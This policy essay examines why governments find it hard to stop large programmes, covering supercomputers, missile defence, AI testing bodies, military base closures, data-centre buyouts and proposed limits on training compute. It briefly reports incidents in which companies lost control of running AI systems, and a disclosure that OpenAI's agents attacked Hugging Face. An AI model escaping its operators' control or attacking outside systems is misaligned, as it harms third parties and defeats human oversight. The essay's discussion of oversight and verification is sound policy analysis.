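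The incidents have probably made compulsory testing and audits more likely than compulsory limits on AI compute. Companies lost control of systems they were already running, which is a better argument for inspecting those systems than for building fewer data centres. Some of the six companies also want inspection rules, and none has asked for a ban on construction. BAAJA's passage after the incidents suggests that they did not turn Congress against building more data centres, although the bill had been under negotiation for years and few members would have seen it as a vote on AI safety.

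A worse incident could change votes quickly. Senate support for the supersonic airliner collapsed within about a year, but its opponents needed only a majority to withhold the money.

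## Publicly funded supercomputers and safety-critical programmes

A government that pays for its own AI compute can cut it back without a ban by withholding funds, as Congress did with the supersonic airliner. In the closest precedent, a new British government stopped the country's largest public computing project in 2024, then agreed less than a year later to fund a similar machine at the same university.

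### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 the Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh to host Britain's first exascale computer, one that can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. It promised £800 million for the machine and another £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a set of public computers for AI research. Labour won the July 2024 election and withdrew both promises on 2 August. It said the Conservatives had never included the money in their spending plans, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK government shelves £1.3bn of tech and AI projects*. Rachel Reeves, the new chancellor, had just accused them of leaving a £22 billion shortfall in the public finances, as Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation science's HS2 moment* reports.

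Little of the Edinburgh project existed yet. The university had spent £31 million on a new wing to house the computer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. That was less than 4% of the machine's planned cost, and the government had not announced a manufacturer. The AI Research Resource was further along. It had already received £300 million, according to Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment*, and ministers went ahead with the computers this money was buying in Bristol and Cambridge.

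The protests came mainly from people who wanted to use the machine or house it, and none of them could cite a factory that was about to close. The university lobbied politicians to restore the money. Coveney and Highfield (2024) called for a long-term plan that would survive changes of government in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*. A spokesman for Scotland's finance industry warned that other financial centres would get ahead, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Threat to supercomputer a blow for Scots finance* (2024).

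In June 2025 Reeves promised up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh machine. The government had already said it would expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, a larger commitment than the one it had withdrawn. It probably reversed course because Reeves had changed her borrowing rules in October 2024 to allow more investment, and because Labour had made AI part of its plan for economic growth. Ministers may also have been thinking of the Scottish Parliament election due in May 2026. Suppliers can't explain the reversal, because the machine still had no manufacturer.

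British ministers could make both decisions almost alone. Members of Congress put the V-22 aircraft back in the US budget every year, but a Scottish MP could not do the same for the computer because only the government can propose new spending in the House of Commons.

Construction began in June 2026, and the building's frame was complete by September, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. The manufacturer had still not been chosen that autumn, and the service should open in early 2028, according to the centre's newsletter (EPCC, 2026). The original computer was supposed to start in 2025. Ten months without funding may therefore have delayed researchers by up to three years, although the original computer probably would not have been ready in 2025 anyway, since no manufacturer had been announced by August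 2024. Until someone signs a contract for the hardware, a future chancellor could stop the project again without owing a manufacturer anything.

### The US Energy Department's computers

The US Department of Energy spends about $1 billion a year on its main scientific supercomputing programme, and its nuclear-weapons branch buys its own machines. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 would give the department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, so the computing programme equals about 2% of that.

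The US Department of Energy has few big suppliers of supercomputers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built all three of the department's exascale machines, using AMD's chips in two and Intel's in the third. Each cost roughly $500 million to $600 million. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois ordered the Intel machine, Aurora, in 2015 for delivery in 2018, but Intel abandoned the chip it was meant to use. The department then ordered a much faster computer instead, and Intel and its partners finished installing it in 2023. Although few suppliers had a stake in Aurora, the department kept the project going through a five-year delay because the laboratory still needed a computer.

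The laboratories are better placed than the manufacturers to defend the programme because they employ thousands of people permanently and their representatives in Congress know them well. Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the House subcommittee that writes the department's budget, represents Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which has one of the exascale machines. An energy secretary who wanted to cancel that machine would have to contend with him, whereas a chancellor could cancel Edinburgh's computer with an announcement.

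Nvidia has started to fund some of this public compute as well as sell to it. *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) describes the company's promise of $1 billion over five years for American research, and its support for seven more systems at Argonne and Los Alamos. The promised $200 million a year equals about a fifth of the department's scientific computing budget, though not all of it will go there. Lilly points out that the plan also trains scientists to use Nvidia's software. Scientists who write their programs for one company's chips have a reason to defend its next contract, although they might defend any computer that ran their programs equally well.

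Public funding for AI is growing while funding for other research shrinks. At a hearing in July 2026, the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science. Its senior science adviser acknowledged at the same hearing that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Pentagon has asked for $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own. That request depended on a separate budget bill that Republicans had not passed when they lost Congress in November.

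Some governments are also spreading public compute among more institutions. Britain divided £76 million among four universities in 2026, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*, and the University of Kentucky joined 14 others in a shared computing consortium. The British funder said it wanted to offer researchers different kinds of hardware, which is a reasonable aim. Spreading compute this way could still make cuts harder, because each university now has a machine and staff to lose.

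### The missile defence that Congress closed

The United States has already closed one missile defence system. In the late 1960s the Johnson administration's Sentinel programme planned to place nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities. Residents of suburbs around Boston, Chicago and Seattle did not want warheads nearby. In 1969 President Nixon moved the planned sites to remote missile fields and renamed the programme Safeguard. A Senate amendment to stop it failed on a tied vote that August.

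Treaties with the Soviet Union then limited each country to two defended sites and later to one. The programme had cost about $6 billion by the time the American site, near Nekoma in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House voted the next day to close the site. The Senate agreed in November, and the Army began shutting it down early in 1976.

Safeguard suggests that resistance to dismantling a finished system depends on who is still being paid, whereas Spinney's account of supplier power implies that such resistance should be the fiercest. The companies that made Safeguard's radars and missiles had delivered them, and the treaty ruled out another site, so they had little left to sell. The people with most to lose lived in a few farming towns in one of the least populous states. The military case for keeping the site was also weak, because Soviet missiles now carried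 several warheads each and could overwhelm its 100 interceptors. The Army itself had reportedly planned to reduce the site's readiness in 1976.

The government kept one of Safeguard's radars, which could detect missiles and track satellites, and it still operates. This fits the pattern in the weapons cases, where programmes survived if an agency needed them and had no substitute.

### Golden Dome

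In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield, later named Golden Dome. It would combine existing ground-based weapons with interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be finished before he left office. The Pentagon's estimate has since risen to $185 billion, and MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* gives an expected completion date of 2035.

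The $1.2 trillion estimate comes from the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs. About $720 billion of it is for interceptors in orbit, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The budget office calculated that hitting 10 long-range missiles launched almost together would require 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, or about $172 billion for the first set. Each would last only five years, so the government would have to spend about $35 billion a year to replace nearly 1,600 of them.

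The estimate covers what Trump's order demanded, which may differ from what the Pentagon is building. An official at the budget office complained in August that the programme's office had refused to meet its analysts, according to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026). The next day General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, called the $1.2 trillion figure a "myth". The two figures also cover different periods. While the design is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the gap reflects front-loaded spending or plans for a much smaller shield than Trump described.

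Safeguard's manufacturers finished their work and left, but because the satellites have short lives, a company that built interceptors for Golden Dome would have orders for as long as the shield existed. AI chip suppliers also get repeat orders, since data centres replace the chips every few years. Congress will probably find it easier to stop the interceptors before production begins. Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* makes this argument for ending the programme now, though Cato also thinks the shield would be ineffective and destabilising at any price.

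### Two thousand companies on a list

By early 2026 the Missile Defense Agency had put more than 2,000 companies on a Golden Dome contract list that allows up to $151 billion in orders. A place on the list lets a company compete for those orders, but it brings almost no money and does not require the company to hire anyone. A map of these companies would probably look as impressive as Northrop's map of B-2 suppliers. It would probably be even weaker evidence that the companies depend on the programme, because most of the firms on Northrop's map had made sales.

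Smaller lists of suppliers show more clearly which companies have something to lose. Twelve companies hold 20 agreements to develop prototypes of the orbiting interceptors, worth up to $3.2 billion in total. If the government pays the maximum, the average agreement is worth $160 million, enough to fund both engineering and lobbying. Even these companies have no promise of production, and Guetlein told legislators that if the interceptors prove unaffordable, "we will not go into production".

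SpaceX received $6.45 billion without competition for two related Space Force projects, a satellite data network and a system for tracking aircraft from orbit, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). That is twice the maximum value of all 20 interceptor agreements. Senators want to spend more on both projects but require several suppliers, presumably to lower prices and reduce dependence on one firm. The rule would also give more companies, in more places, a reason to defend the spending.

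A place on the list could still matter to politicians, because a small firm can tell its member of Congress that it hopes for an order, and the member can announce that a local company has been selected. But the hope of an order gives the member little reason to oppose party leaders. Congress cut most of the clean-energy tax credits even after companies had announced factories.

### Golden Dome's money in late 2026

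Congress approved roughly $24 billion for the Golden Dome shield in the tax and spending law of 2025, according to WMUK's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Federal News Network puts the figure at $22.5 billion. Guetlein said in August that the Pentagon had committed 90% of that money, and a new Congress can't easily recover the committed funds.

The next year's money is much less secure. The administration asked for about $17.5 billion for fiscal 2027 but put only $398 million in the regular budget. It wanted the rest through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Defense Daily reports that, after the election, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee said Congress was "out of time" for such a bill. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reports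 that the White House has asked for $5 billion more in the next stopgap spending law.

In November the Republicans who control the Senate Appropriations Committee drafted a defence bill with $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. This is about $8 billion below the full request but more than 20 times the amount in the regular budget. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports the committee's view that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme. The senators seem to have wanted steadier funding for Golden Dome, so their cut is little evidence of whether its suppliers could save it from opponents.

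Those opponents will control both chambers in January. Shares in Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman fell after the election because investors expected less military spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*. Democrats may still accept a smaller shield, because some of the money buys ordinary radars and interceptors that the armed forces want anyway.

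### The bodies that test AI

Golden Dome is meant to prevent a disaster, and thousands of companies hope to work on it. The government bodies that test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, also exist to prevent disasters, but they mostly employ experts and buy little.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Name at foundation in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
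| Changes of name | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), then Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (2026) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Probably a few dozen | More than three times as many |
| Power to block an AI system | None | None |

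The British budget in the table is an estimate based on two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and puts British funding at almost six times the American level.

In April 2026 the White House removed the American centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics worry that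 officials there could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

The centre also had little say in 2026 when the administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. Transformer reports that presidential advisers and business leaders fought over the decision on Anthropic, while the centre's own tests of the model seem to have counted for little. The centre's British counterpart has closer ties to people in power. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and it works with the national cyber-security agency. If a programme is safest when other parts of government need it, the British institute is much better protected than the centre.

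### Testing against compute

If suppliers protect a programme from cuts, safety spending should be easier to cut than spending on the compute it examines, because it is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, the American centre's $10 million would pay for about ten hours.

So far, the budgets don't support the prediction. The American centre has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, so its budget has fallen slightly after inflation but has not been cut. In August 2024 the British government withdrew £1.3 billion from compute and kept its AI Safety Institute. This is the opposite of the predicted result, but it is a poor test because the Edinburgh computer had no manufacturer to defend it. Closing the institute would also have saved too little to justify a finance minister's attention.

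A small body is easier to neglect or control than to abolish. The White House dismissed a director and stopped publication without asking Congress, and no town lost a factory. Stopping work on a bomber for a few months would have met more resistance. According to Transformer, the centre "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined", which its budget alone would not show.

The centre's supporters include companies it tests. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That request may be self-interested as well as sincere, because the centre's testing is voluntary and a respected national tester might spare companies a patchwork of stricter state rules. Legislators of both parties also support the centre, and in June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish it in law.

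The bill sets funding at $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, said at a July hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. He cited that week's disclosure that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Trump's science adviser agreed at the hearing that the centre needed more.

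In November the centre's budget was still $10 million. Even if the bill became law, Congress would have to appropriate the money, and until then stopgap laws keep a small body's budget at its old level, however alarming the news has been. The House's regular spending bill might be worse for the centre. According to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026), it would cut funding for a group of science agencies that includes the centre's parent by 31%. The Senate will probably insist on a smaller cut.

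Larger accidents have led to funding faster. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, 11 workers died and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for three months. After the explosion, Congress raised the budget for offshore inspections and the government hired many more inspectors.

The low chance of a disaster in any one term helps to explain why politicians so often wait for an accident before they act. Suppose inspectors keep the chance of a disaster at 1% a year, and a budget cut would double it. Over a four-year term, the cut would raise the chance of a disaster from about 4% to about 8%. A politician who makes the cut therefore has about a 92% chance of leaving office with the savings and no disaster to explain, so even if the cut was reckless, voters will usually see no sign of it.

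### What politicians gain and lose by invoking safety

Calling a programme "safety" work makes it harder to cut, because anyone who cuts it can expect blame if a disaster follows. Trump made a safety case for Golden Dome, citing the growing threat from foreign missiles. The label protects a programme most when voters can picture the danger, and more people can picture a missile than the harms an AI testing laboratory prevents.

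Both governments nevertheless removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies. British ministers said their institute would concentrate on crime and national security. American officials said theirs would concentrate on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, although Obernolte thought it had kept many of its functions. In Washington, "safety" had become associated with the Biden administration's rules, so the new name may have helped the centre survive the change of government. The new name may also have made it easier for officials to treat dangerous failures as a secondary concern.

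A safety failure can also end a programme. Fukushima led Germany to close its nuclear plants, and the Clinch River reactor reportedly lost several votes because of a film of exploding concrete. But the V-22 programme survived several fatal crashes. Its crews bore most of the risk, and the Marines had no other aircraft like it. People who live near a reactor did not volunteer for the risk and can get electricity from elsewhere. By that reasoning, a failure at an AI company would threaten AI compute most if it hurt bystanders who could easily do without the product.

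Cutting public compute in the name of safety can also damage safety work. When Britain founded its AI testing institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource. In 2024, ministers withdrew £500 million, some of which would have bought computers for testing AI.

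## Ways to lower the political cost of stopping

Governments have sometimes weakened suppliers' resistance to a cut by shifting the blame for it, compensating those who lose out, or deciding on it before many stand to lose.

### One list of bases

A 1977 law had almost ended closures of large military bases, so in 1988 Congress had an independent commission choose which bases to close. Further rounds followed in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) describes the procedure. The Defense Secretary proposes closures, and the commission holds hearings and settles the final list. If the president accepts the list, the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the whole list within 45 days. The Pentagon must then finish them within about six years.

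Suppose the list closes bases in 40 House districts. Under ordinary rules, those 40 members could trade votes with colleagues to protect each base. With a single list, they can save their own bases only by rejecting every closure, and the other 395 members have little reason to help. If the president vetoes the rejection, they need 290 House votes to override the veto. The 40 members can vote against the list and tell their constituents they fought it, without stopping the closures.

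The first four rounds named 97 major bases for closure or reorganisation and affected 451 installations in all, according to *Military Base Closures* (Lockwood, 2002). The Pentagon estimated net savings by then at about $15.5 billion.

The 2005 round of base closures disappointed Congress. The Pentagon used it to reorganise its forces and put up new buildings as well as to close old ones. GAO found that the cost rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, while the expected savings over 20 years fell from $36 billion to $9.9 billion. It also found that 75 of the 182 recommendations would cost more than they saved over that period, compared with the 30 the commission had expected.

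Congress has not allowed another round of base closures since 2005. It refused the Pentagon's requests for fiscal 2013 to 2018, and the Pentagon then stopped asking. Members could cite the cost of the 2005 round and GAO's finding that the Pentagon's estimates of surplus space were unreliable, but they may also have wanted to protect their own bases. A 2018 law let governors volunteer bases in their own states if each closure would pay for itself within five years of completion. This addressed the complaint about cost, but eight months later no governor had volunteered one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*.

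The Pentagon's plan to reduce services at many military hospitals is an example of what can happen without a commission. In June 2026 a House subcommittee proposed blocking changes at 41 facilities and restoring any staff already removed. Military Times' *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities* (2026) also describes reasons for the proposal besides local jobs: earlier cuts had left military doctors with too few patients to keep up their skills, and the Pentagon had told Congress little about its plans.

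A similar commission could choose which data-centre tax breaks a state should end, or which public supercomputers the Energy Department should close. It would work poorly for private data centres, because the government doesn't own them. It would also be slow. The 2005 round took about ten years from authorisation to completion, while the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

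A commission also works only if legislators agree beforehand that something must be cut. In the early 1990s, most of them accepted that the armed forces would shrink after the Cold War. Congress hasn't reached a similar agreement about AI compute, and a commission can't create one.

### Germany's payment to its nuclear operators

A 2002 German law set how much electricity each nuclear plant could generate before it had to close. In December 2010 a new government raised these limits by an average of 12 years' output per plant. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament cancelled the increase and set a closing date for every reactor. Several operators challenged these changes in court.

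The nuclear companies won only part of their case, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its judgment, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). The court held that the closures were not an expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing and a licence to run a reactor was not itself property. The government also owed nothing for the allowances it had added in 2010, because adding them was a political decision and the companies had done nothing to earn them.

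The 2002 allowances were different because they compensated the companies for the original phase-out, and two companies could no longer use all of theirs before the new closing dates. The Federal Constitutional Court also protected investments that operators had made in their plants between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011, when the law gave them reason to expect the plants to run longer. It ordered parliament to correct both faults by June 2018. Parliament passed a law that year, but the court held in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the law had never taken effect.

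In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay nuclear plant operators €2.428 billion. Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators* gives the shares as €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. RWE (2021) gives the rate for lost output as €33.22 per megawatt-hour. RWE's share therefore consisted of about €860 million for 25.9 million megawatt-hours of lost output and €20 million for wasted investments. E.ON's share was only a fraction of the several hundred million euros it said it had invested in extending its plants' lives, in a 2016 statement reproduced in FluxEnergie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*.

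In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But the money came ten years after parliament had voted for the closures by a large majority, so it can't have won that vote. The settlement is good evidence that compensation can end a legal dispute, but weak evidence that it makes politicians more willing to order closures. The 2002 allowances may be the better model, because they let owners keep earning from plants they had already paid for.

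### What a data centre would cost to buy out

American governments often owe no compensation for a site without vested rights, so paying it would sometimes be a political choice. The amount depends mainly on how much the owner has built. The table compares two 100-megawatt sites, one that has its permits but no building and one that has operated for two years.

| | Permitted but unbuilt | Operating for two years |
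|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | $20 million | $4.4 billion |
| Value lost through age | None | $1.4 billion |
| Value the owner can recover | $5 million | $1.2 billion |
| Compensation | $15 million | $1.8 billion |

The first column assumes that $5 million went on land the developer can resell. The $20 million is close to a real case. The developer of a planned data centre in Urbana, Ohio, says it has spent over $19 million on the project, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026). The second column uses Epoch AI's construction costs of $3 billion for computing hardware and $1.4 billion for everything else. It assumes that the hardware loses its value evenly over five years and the rest over 14, and that the owner can resell or reuse the hardware for two-thirds of its remaining value. Neither column includes lost profits.

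On these assumptions, the operating site costs 120 times as much to buy out. A government could reduce the bill by letting the site run for three more years and forbidding the owner to replace the chips. The hardware would then be worth nothing, and the rest of the site would be worth at most $900 million. Germany's 2002 allowances worked in a similar way.

Developers may ask for much more than they have spent. The company whose $100 million lawsuit led Hill County, Texas, to drop its moratorium had invested "millions" in an unbuilt 1,235-megawatt site, according to KXXV's *$100M lawsuit filed against Hill County officials over data center moratorium*. KJZZ's *Court* (2026) explains that Arizona voters passed a law in 2006 that makes governments pay when a new land-use rule lowers the value of property, unless the rule protects public health. Under such a law, even a mild restriction can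 be expensive. A developer in Phoenix wants over $54 million for lost property value after the city required special permits for data centres. The developer objected to the cost of better cooling and soundproofing.

Some of these developers can argue, like the German operators, that the government encouraged them to invest. Urbana rezoned the developer's land for data centres in April 2025 and agreed a tax break that November, then passed a moratorium in March 2026 and a ban in June. In Georgia, a company suing DeKalb County for $30 million claims that the county promised it could build, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). It is too early to know how courts will treat these claims. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed one developer's suit, partly because the suit was inconsistent about which property right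 the developer held, but left the developer free to sue again (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

Compensation also encourages firms to build. A developer that fears a ban would normally wait before installing $3 billion of chips, but it can go ahead if the government has promised to cover its losses, because taxpayers then carry much of the risk. A legislature considering a ban could reduce this problem by announcing a date after which new spending earns no compensation. The German court set a similar cutoff, protecting investments only until the day the environment ministry announced a moratorium on nuclear power.

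### Deciding in stages

A government can avoid most of these payments by releasing money or permits only when a project passes stated tests. Congress did this with the Sergeant York gun, withholding money for further production until the Army had tested it. The Pentagon cancelled the gun after the tests went badly, but the Army had already spent about $1.8 billion because it had ordered guns long before then.

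A one-gigawatt data centre built in four equal phases would cost about $11 billion per phase, by Epoch AI's figures. A regulator that tests the site after the first phase can still prevent $33 billion of spending, but after the third phase it can prevent only $11 billion. Cohen and Noll's argument about timing also supports testing early, before most of the builders and suppliers have arrived.

The method works well for problems that can be observed at a building, such as noise, water use and strain on the grid. It works less well for dangerous AI, because a data centre's first phase may run harmless software for years before a company uses the site to train a dangerous model. Passing the test would therefore be weak evidence that later phases are safe. The regulator would have to test the models as well as the site.

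Firms can also weaken the tests they must pass. They know more about their technology than the regulator does, and they may help write the rules, as an Entergy executive did when he drafted motions for Louisiana's utility commissioners. *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) reports that, after the lawsuit, Hill County replaced its moratorium with a checklist of requirements for developers. A checklist can stop a bad project if its standards are strict, but a county that fears another lawsuit has a reason to make them easy to meet.

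### Permission that expires

A sunset date ends a programme or permission automatically unless somebody renews it, so its defenders have to win a vote. Similarly, the law on leasing military land generally limits leases to five years and lets the armed services revoke them, but the head of a service can waive both limits for national defence or the public interest. On 19 November 2026 the Army invited companies to build power plants, with optional data centres, at nine bases, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases*. Few lenders would finance a power plant on a five-year lease, so developers will probably ask for waivers.

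A sunset date can also end a legal power but leave long-term costs in place. In August 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for the power to sell military property and spend the proceeds on programmes such as Golden Dome and AI data centres. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome* reports that the power would lapse after five years, but that the Pentagon could lease buildings back for up to 50. Its lease obligations could therefore outlast the power by decades. Similarly, the power to close bases by commission expired in 2006, which made it easy for Congress to stop closing them.

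For AI compute, a state could issue operating licences that expire after five years. Owners would be due to replace much of their hardware by then, so a refusal would cost them less than at most other times. But by the renewal date, a county may rely on the site's taxes and a utility may have built power plants for it. Legislators could end up renewing the licences as routinely as they pass stopgap spending laws.

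### Other work for the losers

Towns that lost a military base got help. A town could set up an authority to plan the land's reuse, and the Pentagon paid for advice and could hand over the land cheaply, or for nothing, if the plan created jobs. By 2023 the Pentagon had finished transferring the land at all but 42 of the 424 bases on its closure lists. Pollution is one cause of delay. At the Concord naval weapons station in California, which was on the 2005 list, the Pentagon had transferred only 59 of 5,031 acres by 2017.

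A data centre has so few permanent staff that replacing their incomes would be cheap. Meta expects to employ 1,000 people in Richland Parish, and paying each of them $100,000 a year for five years would cost $500 million, or 1% of its announced investment. Builders could move to power lines and other projects if enough of these started at the right time, much as the Wisconsin shipyard got landing ships to build after it lost its frigates.

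New jobs for workers would do little for the local governments and investors who also lose from cutbacks. Loudoun County, for example, would have to replace about a third of its revenue. A government might cover a county's lost taxes with payments that shrink each year, but it would be hard to justify compensating investors, such as Nvidia's shareholders, for profits they had only hoped to make.

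### Limiting what chips do

A government could instead leave the buildings open and restrict how companies use the chips. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building AI that far exceeds human abilities. The proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Companies could keep running existing models.

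The limit has to apply to how chips are used, because the same chips could serve customers legally for years and then break the rule within days. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would take about three days to reach 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen would need about five years, and the proposal would allow no more than that number, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites.

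*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favours controlling how chips are used over shutting them off, because AI systems may be providing valuable or critical services and a shutdown could cause large losses. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared computation and check that the results match, or use measurements from the chips to distinguish training from ordinary service. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods for verifying and enforcing such agreements.

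Utilities, counties and technicians would keep most of their income under a limit like this, which would leave far fewer legislators with a local reason to oppose it. The few companies that train the most capable models would lose the most. Chip makers and builders would lose too, because much current construction is based on the expectation of better models than today's. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would hurt industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

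The limit would also have to tighten over time, because better methods let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. The proposal therefore restricts some AI research, which is harder to inspect than a warehouse of chips. Developers may eventually be able to train a large model using small groups of chips in different places.

A limit on how data centres are used would not help people who object to their noise or their effect on bills, so it would lose some of the allies that a moratorium attracts. It would also leave the chips in place, so a government that abandoned the agreement could start a banned training run within days. After a halt to construction, it might first have to spend years building. If the limit later proved too weak, the government would have to close data centres that more customers and local people depended on by then.
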